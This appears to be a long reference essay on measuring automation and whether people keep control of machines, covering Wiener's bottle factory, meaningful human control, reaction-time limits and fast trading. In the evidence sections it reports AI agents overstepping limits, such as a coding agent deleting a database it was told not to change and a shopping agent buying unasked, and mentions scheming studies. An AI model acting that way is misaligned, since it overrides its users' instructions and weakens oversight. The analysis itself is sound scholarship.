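A single number also doesn't show which parts of a task are automated. Johnson's thermostat measured the temperature automatically, but the janitor still controlled the furnace entirely. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens noted in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000) that the ten levels mainly describe deciding and acting. They divided a task into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it) and rated the automation of each separately from low to high. For risky work, they favoured automating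 the first two extensively but were more cautious about automating the choice, unless people would have no time to respond.

A modern lift rates high on gathering information and on analysis, because it registers every button press and the position of every car, then works out which car can arrive soonest. Its rating for making decisions depends on the decision. It picks a car automatically and lights an indicator, which is about level 7, but the passenger alone chooses the floor, which is level 1. The lift then moves the car and doors itself.

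An AI agent that repairs software is harder to rate. In a case that Anthropic describes, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude examined the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, found an obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Information gathering and analysis both rate high. Claude also chose and ran its own tests, so those small decisions rate at level 7 or above. The level for the repair itself depends on the rules for installing it. The agent works at level 5 if an engineer must approve the change, and at level 7 if it may install the change and report afterwards. A company could switch between the two by editing a line in a settings file, without changing the AI model.

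### Robots, web traffic and code

Nobody has measured the share of all decisions that machines make. The available figures cover particular machines or activities, and each depends on what the people compiling it chose to count.

Factory robots have the most consistent statistics. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the number of industrial robots in use rose by 9% in 2025 to 5 million, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. The federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029. In November the International Federation of Robotics (2026) put the world average at 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or one for every 66 employees. South Korea has 1,066 per 10,000, or about one for every nine.

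These figures cover only reprogrammable arms and similar machines that move along at least three axes, so they leave out machines built for a single job, such as a bottling line. Most of the work is routine. According to Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*, 59% of the new robots handle parts or tend other machines, and 16% weld or solder.

Web traffic has moved further towards machines, though estimates of their share differ by a factor of two. Shrivastava (2026) reports in *AI bots are reshaping the internet as human traffic loses dominance* that in June 2026 automated programs, or bots, made 57.5% of the web requests that the network company Cloudflare tracks. Cloudflare's chief executive called this the first time that bots had overtaken people, but Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) puts the automated share at already 51% in 2024 and over 53% in 2025.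 The security firm DataDome found a share of only about 26.5% on more than 75,000 customer sites between July 2025 and June 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (2026). All three companies sell tools for managing bots.

The choice of what to count may explain part of the difference. The bot share in Cloudflare's *Worldwide Overview* covers only requests for the pages themselves. Suppose a person and a bot each visit a page with 30 images and scripts. The person's browser makes 31 requests, while a simple bot may request only the page. The bot then accounts for half of the page requests but only one in 32 of all requests, or about 3%.

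Bots' share of web traffic can grow even while people use the web more. Human traffic on DataDome's customer sites grew by 13.2% over the year, but malicious bot traffic grew by 124%. Not every bot request represents a decision that a person used to make. Search engines' crawlers copy pages so that people can find them, and an AI assistant may open several sites to answer one question. Agents that log in and buy things come closer to taking over decisions. DataDome found that AI bots' visits to login pages rose more than eightfold in the first half of 2026.

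Software companies have handed more demanding work to machines, and have done so faster. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that AI generated 75% of Google's new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn and 25% in 2024. These companies are ahead of the industry. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey of 1,149 software professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025, a broader category than code AI generated outright.

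Much of the AI-written code adds to what engineers used to produce rather than replacing it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Even if Claude had written all of it, only an eighth would have replaced the engineers' old output. Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, so the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra work would never have been done without Claude. In April 2026 it made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

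People remain heavily involved in work done by machines. Google's engineers must approve the code that AI generates, according to EconoTimes. At Anthropic, agents' working hours overtook those of staff in March 2026, but agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI agents made coding more productive but created a bottleneck in code review, as reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. A queue for approval shows that people can still refuse changes, but not how carefully they check them. Machines are also taking on some of the checking. An automated reviewer now reads proposed changes at Anthropic, and the company calculates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind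 past failures of the claude.ai website.

### Automation and control as separate dimensions

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argued in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence: Reliable, Safe & Trustworthy* (2020) that automation can increase without reducing human control, although the ten-level scale seems to imply a trade-off between them. He plotted automation and human control on separate axes, so a design can be high or low on either. A piano has little automation and gives the player full control. An airbag is highly automated and gives the driver no control at the moment it inflates. A digital camera is high on both because it sets the focus and exposure, while the photographer chooses the subject, frames the picture, and can discard it and try again.

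The older scale still holds for any single decision, since a photographer does not set the focus if the camera does. But giving up the focus can strengthen the photographer's control over the picture as a whole, which is another example of Di Nucci's control paradox. The gain depends on the design, because a camera that chose the focus and allowed neither a preview nor a second shot would be just as automated but would leave the photographer with less control. The chart also does not guarantee that every task has a design that is high in both automation and human control. An airbag has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second, so people can control it only beforehand, by deciding when it should fire.

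A rising share of automated decisions shows that people are delegating more to machines, but does not by itself show that they have lost control. Suppose that two banks each let a scoring program settle 90% of loan applications. At one, loan officers can see why the program refused someone, reverse the refusal and change the passing score, so the bank still controls its lending. The other bank has lost that control, because the supplier has locked the program and the staff who could judge an application themselves have left.

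## What would count as evidence that control has shifted

Five questions distinguish the bank that kept control of its lending from the one that lost it:

1. Could the responsible people notice the problem in time?
2. Could they stop the machine before it did the harm?
3. Could they take the task back at a bearable cost?
4. When they changed their goals, did outcomes follow?
5. Did the control they lost pass to a machine, to other people, or to no one?

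The bank with the locked program can neither take lending back nor redirect it, and its supplier holds the control it lost.

The list is this reference's own, but its ideas come from the literature. Noticing and stopping are standard requirements of oversight. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), people oversee a machine effectively only if they have the power to affect it, know enough about what is happening, have self-control, and intend to do the job properly. Similarly, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that overseers can detect anomalies, override or reverse an output, and bring the system to a safe halt (European Commission, *Article 14*). Neither text covers who gains the control that others lose.

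### A factory that makes too many bottles

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, imagined a bottle factory programmed to maximize output. Unsalable bottles may bankrupt the factory before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier.

Wiener gave no figures, but some invented ones help. Suppose the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day at 10 cents each, and customers buy 60,000. The surplus costs $4,000 a day. If the owner can afford to lose $500,000, the money will last 125 days. To save the business, the owner needs

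time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < reserves ÷ daily loss

A weekly count of the warehouse would reveal the surplus after a loss of $28,000. An owner who relied on half-yearly accounts would discover it after about 180 days and a loss of $720,000, almost two months too late. Chin and colleagues call figures like those in the half-yearly accounts lagging indicators, because they confirm past trends but give no advance warning.

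The owner could have stopped the factory on any of those days, because the switch worked. Wiener compares this failure to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which patients have sound muscles but cannot stand, because their nerves do not carry signals about where their limbs are. A broken switch would be more like paralysis. The two failures need different remedies. More frequent stock counts would have saved Wiener's owner, but a second switch would not have helped.

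The owner can still take the task back on day 60, when the loss is $240,000. The owner can afford that, and any foremen who used to set production by hand can do so again. By day 180 it is too late, because the owner can't pay the foremen, even if they still know how to do the work.

Suppose the owner notices the surplus on day 60 and changes the target from maximum output to matching orders. If the surplus stops, outcomes have followed the new goal. If managers keep the line at full speed because their bonuses depend on output, the owner has a working switch and an editable program but still does not control the result. Wiener warned that when people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they must be sure that the purpose they gave it is what they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". The owner wanted profit, and maximum output served that purpose only while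 every bottle sold.

At first, nobody gained the control that the owner lost, and the machine had no more control over the business than on its first day. After the bankruptcy, the creditors would take charge. The example therefore began with the owner's failure to notice and ended with the permanent loss of their control to other people, even though a machine did everything that caused it.

### How bad, and how hard to end

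The five questions help identify where control failed, and Stix and colleagues use two scales to judge how much the failure matters. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm, which includes preventing the AI system from doing more damage and halting the process it has already set off. They compare this to stopping a row of falling dominoes partway, without having to stand the fallen ones back up.

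An episode has low persistence, however severe it is. The bottle factory has had an episode if the weekly count catches the surplus. A lasting loss within one field has high persistence but leaves other fields working. This would happen if every bottle maker in a country ran the same faulty program and nobody could replace it for years. People could still use banks, courts and outside engineers to repair the industry. A general loss is persistent and severe, and extends across most of what people depend on, so those banks, courts and engineers would have failed too.

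Stix and colleagues set the lower limit for loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure they adapted from a US government threshold for national emergencies. Two real incidents fall far below it. In one, an AI coding agent deleted a company's database after being told to change nothing. In the other, OpenAI's Operator agent bought a product when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest one. Stix and colleagues class both as deviations, but add that some small incidents may be early signs of larger ones.

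Their measurements are less useful than their scales. From 130 publications they drew 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They used the same estimate for both severity and persistence, which cannot distinguish a blackout that costs billions but ends in a day from a minor injustice that nobody manages to correct for 20 years. Two scales are most needed in such cases, so evidence of severity should show the size of the harm, and evidence of persistence should show how much time and effort people needed to end it.

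### Meaningful human control

Another test is whether humans keep "meaningful human control." Liu and Xu trace the phrase to a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons by the campaign group Article 36, and note that it still has no universally accepted definition. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most developed account, with two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

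Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and the relevant facts around it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. They illustrate it with a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. The program was detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, so it seemed to work perfectly, but a photograph of a husky in snow would have exposed the mistake.

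People can seem to control a machine when its output only happens to match what they want. A bottle factory's output might match demand for years, and the owner would seem to be in control until sales fell. Good results in steady conditions are therefore poor evidence that people can redirect a machine. Better evidence comes from how it behaved when their goals or circumstances changed. Control can also be a matter of degree. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes tracking as the extent to which a system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons, and Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, treats scientists' control over their tools as a continuum.

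Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the factory's programmer knew that the program ignored sales but thought watching the stock was the owner's job, while the owner accepted responsibility for the business but believed the program allowed for sales. Neither understood both things, so nobody was in a position to prevent the surplus. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it.

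Scholars disagree about whether a person must also take part in each decision. Peter Asaro and some other critics of autonomous weapons want an operator to decide on every attack shortly before it happens. Roorda replies that commanders can keep control without this if they follow proper targeting procedures before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can work at a distance, but doubt that existing procedures give commanders enough understanding of such weapons. They also point out that a person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is present but not in control.

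The two conditions do not settle who has control. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both. The system also does not have to respond to its operator's reasons if it responds to those of another relevant person, such as a designer or legislator. If the locked lending program follows its supplier's wishes exactly, whether it is under meaningful human control depends on whose reasons count as relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that this is a moral judgement on which people can disagree. Answering the fifth question does not require that judgement, only identifying who lost control and who gained it.

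### Evidence that proves little by itself

Speed matters only in relation to the time available to act. If the bottle factory doubled its output while sales stayed the same, the surplus would cost $14,000 a day and the owner's money would last about 36 days instead of 125. Even then, a weekly count would leave four weeks to act. Wiener observed that trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster.

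A machine's ability to surprise its makers is also weak evidence that they have lost control. Wiener reported that a checkers program could learn to beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play, and concluded that such machines escape their makers' fully effective control. The programmer could no longer foresee the program's moves, and in that narrow sense had lost some control, but had wanted a strong player, got one, and could switch it off. Unpredictable behaviour weakens control when people need to predict what a machine will do to prevent harm.

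An accident shows that something failed once. Chin and colleagues give the example of a truck driver who skids on a wet road, recovers, slows down and arrives safely. The same skid could have ended in a fatal crash, so what happened afterwards is better evidence about control than the skid itself. A high share of automation, as at the two banks, shows only how much people have delegated. These signs are stronger evidence when they occur together. If a fast, unpredictable machine has already caused several accidents, there is good reason to check whether anyone could stop it, but the signs don't replace that check.

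Successful halts, repairs, bans and reversals are evidence against a loss of control. Klarna's return to hiring was a reversal, and the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals changed the atmosphere as well as the law. A halt can count even if nobody is watching when it happens. If the owner of the bottle factory installs a sensor that stops the line when the warehouse is full, the owner has chosen the limit and can change it, so the owner stays in control overnight.

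Such successes still need scrutiny. Halting a project after the money has run out saves nothing, and a ban that everyone ignores is evidence that people have lost control. If a single failure would be irreversible, a long series of successful halts is also less reassuring, because it shows how often people have needed them.

### When nobody finds a loss

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a drug trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for side effects, how many patients they followed and for how long. It also gives the rule of three: if an event never occurs among n patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

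The rule comes from the chance of seeing no events among n patients, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if each patient has probability p of the event. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This assumes that the trial detects every event. If it detects only a fraction d of them, the limit becomes 3/(n × d). Suppose a company reviews 3,000 tasks done by an AI agent and finds no case in which the agent exceeded its instructions. With perfect detection, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If reviewers catch only a tenth of such cases, the limit rises to 1 in 100, and if they catch none, the review puts no limit on the rate.

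Coverage matters for the same reason. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of residents report no burglaries with one where only 10% do. The first result is much better evidence that burglary is rare. Reviews of AI systems often have limited coverage, like the reports from the second city. The evaluator METR, for instance, was not confident that the methods behind an Anthropic risk report would detect a higher risk.

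Poor detection also makes counts of reported incidents hard to interpret. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that the Loss of Control Observatory, a project that collects accounts of AI misbehaviour posted on X, had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026. The observatory considers this an underestimate, because someone must notice an incident, recognise that it matters and post about it. If people noticed 50% of incidents, recognised that 20% of those mattered and reported 5% of that group, 1,600 reports would represent 320,000 incidents. Nobody knows the real percentages, and some posts may describe ordinary software faults. The count could also rise only because more people use AI agents or more of them post.

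Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) point out in *Scheming in the wild* that laboratory tests for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its users do not share, may produce behaviour that never occurs in ordinary use. Such tests also cannot detect an incident as it happens.

Slow losses of control are the hardest to detect because there may be no incident to report. Stix and colleagues describe loss of control as a potentially "creeping problem", since nobody may be able to say when it happened. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may give up authority before anyone detects the decline. It suggests following the same systems over long periods, and draws on earlier work that calls for ways to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. A single survey cannot make that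 distinction. A doctor who accepts 95% of an AI system's diagnoses may be using a good tool or may have stopped thinking. Following the doctor for years, and sometimes switching the system off, could show which explanation is right.

### Findings that would change the verdict

People who decide what counts as evidence only after an event can fit the standard to the conclusion they prefer. Intelligence agencies try to avoid this by listing warning signs beforehand. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Something Mysterious Is Happening* applies this method to AI by listing seven kinds of behaviour, including scheming, that could signal progress towards loss of control. After AI agents broke through their limits in several incidents in 2026, the same institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* rated the events at Level 2 on its risk scale. The seven signs cover only how AI systems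 behave, so they need to be combined with evidence of what people could do in response.

The findings below would move the verdict for any field, whether or not it uses AI:

| Question | Finding that points to loss | Finding that points to control |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Outsiders uncover serious harm that the operators' checks missed for months | Operators find most of the faults that testers plant without warning |
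| Stop | Stop orders repeatedly fail or come after irreversible harm | People halt the machine in time, in both drills and emergencies |
| Take back | Operators try to do without the machine and give up because of cost or missing skills | They run essential services without it for a trial period |
| Redirect | Owners or legislators change the goal, but results stay the same for years | Results move towards the new goal |
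| Who gained | A machine, a supplier or an authority blocks corrections by those who lost control | Those people can still overrule the machine, change supplier or win an appeal |

Deliberate tests provide the best evidence. For example, testers can plant faults to estimate d in the formula above. If they plant 20 and operators find only two, a record with no reported faults is weak evidence that there were none.

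To show a lasting loss of control in one field, the evidence would need to include real attempts by people to take a task back from computers or redirect it, and repeated failures over several years. A single failed attempt shows only an episode of lost control, and a documented recovery would overturn a finding of lasting loss. A general loss of control would require lasting losses at the same time in several fields that people need in order to repair the others, such as energy, finance and government.

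Evidence about individuals could also change the conclusion. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found users who appeared to follow complete AI-written scripts for personal decisions word for word. In user feedback data, conversations with the potential to disempower people became more common over time, though the cause is uncertain. This is a warning sign, but it doesn't show that people have lost control. The case that they have would be much stronger if researchers tracked such users and found that they could no longer make these decisions without the assistant, and weaker if most of them changed course easily when the advice turned out badly.

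## How fast machines weaken and strengthen human control

The owner of Wiener's bottle factory had months to notice the surplus. Many machines leave people far less time, and Wiener thought people could lose control for this reason alone, even if the machines were no cleverer than their makers.

### Wiener's argument from speed

In the same 1960 paper, Wiener attacked a common reassurance: nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in, so they can always interfere with it or change its policy. His argument against this has four steps:

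1. Over a limited range of tasks, machines act far faster and more precisely than people.
2. People may eventually be able to understand everything a machine does, but understanding it can take much longer than the machine takes to do it.
3. To prevent a disaster, people must understand what is going wrong before it happens.
4. If the machine finishes first, their criticism comes too late to matter.

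None of these steps requires the machine to be intelligent or to want anything. A car has no intelligence, but Wiener points out that it may hit a wall before the driver can react and stop it. He also mentions the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns. Wiener writes that if the boy had needed to look up the right charm in his master's library, he might have drowned before finding it.

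The third step is the weakest, because people can sometimes gain the understanding they need in advance. Engineers crash cars in laboratories for years, then let a circuit control when an airbag inflates. Wiener's argument is strongest when nobody can rehearse the real event. His example is a machine that learns when to push the button in a nuclear war. It would have to train on war games, because fighting enough real wars to teach it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from the country's aims, the machine might win on points while sacrificing the country.

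Wiener's example of people as the faster side is science, which develops so slowly that 50 years of it are like a day in a person's life. A single scientist sees so little of the process that they can hardly judge whether their work serves the ends they care about.

### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the company's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. Samuel held that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He allowed an exception only for infrequent malfunctions.

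This answers the part of Wiener's paper that compares intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who dominated their Roman masters, since Samuel could fairly object that a checkers program has no wishes of its own. But it doesn't address the four steps. Suppose a clerk means to delete expired customer records but mistypes the command and selects all of them. The computer deletes 10,000 records a second, as instructed, and after a minute 600,000 are gone. Samuel would be right that every instruction came from a person, but nobody could correct the mistake in time, which was Wiener's concern.

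Samuel's reply is also less convincing for AI systems that learn. People write the training procedure, but it is a stretch to say they intended a response that nobody specified.

Samuel did not change his mind. In the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In draft comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and complained that people who shared them blamed computers for human failings. In the same drafts, he wrote that computers were a million times faster than the brain, which is the first step in Wiener's argument. He also noted that connecting computers to the physical world had proved harder than expected and that the automatic factory was still not fully realised. The two decades before 1981 were therefore only a mild test of Wiener's argument.

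### How quickly people react and decide

A person waiting for one expected signal can press a button about 0.2 seconds after it appears. Choosing between responses takes longer. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a survey of human performance, puts the rate in choice-reaction experiments at about 5 bits per second. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, so at this rate each doubling of the number of options adds about 0.2 seconds. Including the basic 0.2 seconds, a choice takes about 0.4 seconds with two options and about one second with sixteen.

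These times apply only to a person who is watching and already knows what each signal means. Understanding an unfamiliar fault takes much longer. Just reading a 100-word alert takes about 25 seconds at the typical speed of 238 words per minute given in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026).

Zheng and Meister estimate that deliberate human behaviour of all kinds runs at about 10 bits per second. An expert typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. The rate is similar in blindfold speedcubing, where a player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record holder needed 5.5 seconds to memorise the cube's arrangement, out of about 2⁶⁵ possible ones. That is 65 ÷ 5.5, or 11.8 bits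 per second, so slow fingers do not explain the limit.

The figure is a rough average. Measurements over nearly a century mostly fall between 5 and 20 bits per second, according to Scientific American. But Zheng and Meister also list 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. Even the highest of these is tiny compared with the 1.6 billion bits per second they calculate for the light-sensitive cells of one eye.

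Critics object more to what the estimate leaves out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that it ignores the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. He still found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Jiang explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) that the measure counts only choices that change the outcome of a task. When someone turns one face of a Rubik's cube, it counts the choice of turn but not the many small muscle adjustments involved. Jiang also leaves open whether plans form in the brain faster than the body can express them.

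These objections matter more for a pilot flying by hand than for a supervisor reading alerts, because deciding whether to approve a payment or shut down a pump is a conscious task. Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, someone who makes 10 bits of choices per second can cancel at most 10 bits of disturbance per second. If a supervisor oversees 1,000 machines and each needs an evenly balanced yes-or-no decision every ten seconds, the work requires 100 bits per second, ten times what one person can supply. People also cannot catch up by splitting their attention. Zheng and Meister note that when two tasks compete, the second has to wait, and that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. A supervisor who clears the queue by approving everything has no control over the machines, because answers that never vary carry no information.

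People who make choices slowly can still direct a great deal of activity. One bit is enough to stop a machine, and a few words to a driverless taxi set off thousands of small steering corrections. For paralysed people who can speak, Zheng and Meister recommend directing an exoskeleton with a few spoken commands, which needs no brain implant. People can therefore control systems much faster than themselves if they set the goals and the systems carry them out faithfully.

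### How much delay a controller can tolerate

Reaction time matters most when a problem feeds on itself, as when a fire spreads or a boat swings further off course the more it turns. Let x be the size of such a disturbance, which grows at rate a if nobody intervenes. A controller pushes back in proportion to the size it observes, with strength k, but its information is T seconds old:

dx/dt = a × x(t) − k × x(t − T)

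Without any delay, the controller wins whenever k is larger than a. With a delay, a strong correction can overshoot, because the controller is still responding to a disturbance that has already shrunk. If x changes slowly, its size T seconds ago was roughly x − T × dx/dt. Putting this into the equation and rearranging gives

(1 − kT) × dx/dt = −(k − a) × x

The disturbance dies away if k is larger than a and kT is less than 1. Both can be true only if

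a × T < 1

The exact solution allows somewhat stronger corrections than this approximation, but the limit on the delay is the same, and no value of k works once a × T reaches 1.

If a disturbance doubles every D seconds, its growth rate is 0.693 ÷ D, so the longest tolerable delay in correcting it is about 1.44 × D. For a disturbance that doubles every 10 seconds, the limit is about 14 seconds. A person who takes five seconds to notice and respond can hold it steady with a correction of anywhere from 7% to 27% of the observed disturbance per second. At a delay of 14 seconds, the correction must be between 6.9% and 7.2%, which leaves almost no room for error. A practical controller therefore needs a delay well below the limit.

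A process that doubles every 0.1 second grows to 1,024 times its original size in one second. Corrections can stabilise it only if they are delayed by no more than about 0.14 second. That is shorter than the simplest human reaction, so no one who stops to deliberate can stabilise it by reacting to it.

The formula covers only disturbances that grow by themselves and controllers that respond in proportion to their last reading. A controller that can predict where the disturbance is heading may tolerate a longer delay. Stopping a process is also easier than steering it. If the 0.1-second process does no harm until it has grown a thousandfold, an alert person with a finger on the switch has about a second to press it. If that person first has to read a 100-word warning, the harm comes 24 seconds before they can press the switch.

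### When faster machines give people more control

In *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg studied how faster computing can both weaken and strengthen control. His "cybernetic gap" is the difference in speed between a process and the people or machines trying to control it. A wide gap leads to oversteering, as when a slow helmsman corrects a boat's last swing and sends it too far the other way. When a controller becomes fast enough, the system can suddenly become stable, which he calls a "cybernetic feedback shift".

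He adds that nothing changes if the process and its controller speed up equally. In the formula, making a ten times as large and T a tenth as long leaves a × T unchanged. Whether faster computing has cost people control therefore depends on whether it sped up the disturbance or the correction more.

Airbags are a clear gain and protect the driver in Wiener's example of the car and the wall. According to Sandberg, the control unit decides whether to fire the airbag in the first 15 to 30 milliseconds of a crash, about a tenth of the fastest human reaction time. The driver still loses control of the car but is more likely to survive, which matters more. Electronics could make this decision this quickly by the early 1970s, and since then faster computing has mostly made it more sophisticated. Once a controller is fast enough for its task, further speed brings much smaller gains.

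Sandberg's other example is Japan's earthquake warning system, which stops trains before the shaking reaches them. It works because destructive earthquake waves travel only a few kilometres per second, while electronic signals move at close to the speed of light. If a train is 100 km from an earthquake whose waves travel at 4 km per second, the shaking takes 25 seconds to arrive. If sensors near the source detect the earthquake in five seconds, the train has about 20 seconds to brake. A person who had to read a report and phone the driver would use up most of that time.

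Acting faster means acting on less information. Sandberg expects slow-arriving information to limit decisions more than slow computing does. A crash sensor that waits another 10 milliseconds can measure the impact better, but the airbag inflates later. How much uncertainty people should accept depends on how much harm a mistake would do. They can accept more in an earthquake alarm, which delays some passengers if it is false, than in a missile warning, because nobody can call back a missile launched on a false one.

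### Three ways to fall behind

Sandberg describes three ways speed can lead to a loss of control. The most direct is that the controller cannot quickly enough track events or work out how to respond. Both the clerk who mistyped a command and the supervisor of 1,000 machines lose control this way. A quicker controller or a slower machine would help in both cases.

Control can also fail when every part works properly but the parts together behave badly. For example, two online booksellers might use programs that set prices based on each other's. One always charges 1% less than its rival, and the other, which has better reviews, charges 30% more. Every round of updates then multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.3, or about 1.29, so a $20 book passes $1 million after 43 rounds. With daily updates this takes about six weeks, and someone will probably notice, but with updates every second it takes less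 than a minute. Inspecting either program alone would reveal no fault, so someone has to monitor the two together. Sandberg's most extreme example of this kind is AI that rapidly improves its own successors.

In the third case, the parts act on outdated information about each other because each works faster than messages can travel between them. Suppose computers in London and New York each sell 10,000 tickets a second for the same event. A message between them takes at least 27 milliseconds, so each can sell 270 tickets before the other's latest sales reach it. They may sell hundreds of seats twice, although neither has made an error. Faster processors would make this worse, because each computer would sell more tickets before the message arrived. The company could avoid the problem by giving each computer its own share of the seats, so that they no longer need to coordinate every sale.

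### Imposed delays, local control and automatic limits

One remedy is to slow the process down, and Sandberg gives the example of mandatory delays on stock exchanges. A rule that let the booksellers change prices only once a day would lengthen the warning from less than a minute to six weeks. The delay must apply only to the process, because delaying the people who correct it would widen the speed gap. Zheng and Meister mention a similar rule in tournaments of the video game StarCraft, where programs may play against people only if organisers limit them to a rate of actions that people can sustain. By contrast, they write that once the last human driver retires, people can rebuild roads for much faster machines and should then stay off them, as snails should avoid highways. Imposed delays therefore last only while somebody with authority still wants people to take part.

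Another remedy is to put a faster controller close to the problem. Sandberg compares this to governing an empire, which cannot hold a distant province if rebels can dig in before its army arrives. Giving local governors their own armies shortens the delay, but those governors can then rebel too. The risk depends on how much power the local controller has. An airbag circuit can only inflate the airbag, so its owner gives up little control. A program with access to a company's accounts and computers can react to many more problems, but it also has many more ways to pursue the wrong goal.

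Slower layers therefore have to keep the faster ones in check. In Sandberg's example, constitutions change more slowly than laws, and laws more slowly than policies. This works only while each layer can see and understand the one below. Sandberg suggests that regulators' failure to understand new financial instruments contributed to the financial crisis. He also describes an "ethical gap", in which machines move faster than people can settle what goals to give them. Faster safety mechanisms cannot close that gap, because people still need time to argue about what they want. But people can prepare for some emergencies by agreeing beforehand on actions they can start quickly.

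Automatic limits, such as the circuit breakers that halt trading after a sharp price move, apply a decision that people made in advance. Sandberg objects that they stop only the events their designers described and may let anything else through, which creates a false sense of security. An ideal limit would trip whenever there was danger and at no other time. The sensor that stops the bottle factory when its warehouse is full would halt production needlessly if the owner were building up stock for the summer, and it would miss a contaminated batch that sold as fast as the factory made it.

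Designers can partly overcome the objection by measuring harm itself instead of one expected cause. A limit on the factory's daily losses would catch an unsold surplus, a theft, a faulty machine or a cause nobody had listed. But it would act only after some money had been lost, and it would also stop the line on a bad day that needed no intervention. An airbag sensor similarly responds to sudden deceleration whether the car has hit a wall, a tree or a truck, but it gives no protection if the car rolls gently into a river.

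## Financial markets that trade faster than people can react

Financial exchanges are a good place to look for cases where people have lost control because computers act too fast, since computers carry out almost all the trading and record every trade. Researchers have used these records to reconstruct events that ended before any human trader could have understood them.

### How an exchange matches orders

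An electronic exchange keeps an order book for each stock, a list of offers to buy or sell a certain number of shares at a certain price. The spread is the gap between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest price a seller will accept. When someone sends a market order, an order to trade immediately at whatever price is available, the exchange's computer matches it with the best offer first, then the next best, until it has filled the order.

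Suppose buyers want 300 shares at $50.00, 200 at $49.90 and 500 at $49.50. A market order to sell 600 shares uses up the first two bids and part of the third, so the price falls by 1% in the time the computer takes to make three matches. If the buyers at $50.00 had wanted 10,000 shares, the price would not have moved. Traders say the second market has more liquidity. Liquidity can disappear quickly because traders can cancel their bids at any moment.

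For most of the twentieth century, people matched orders by voice and hand on trading floors. *Is high-frequency trading inducing changes in market microstructure and dynamics?* (2010) traces the shift away from floor trading in the United States to 1998 rules that opened the market to electronic trading networks, and to a 2005 revision, after which high-frequency trading grew rapidly. High-frequency traders use programs that place and cancel orders within thousandths or millionths of a second.

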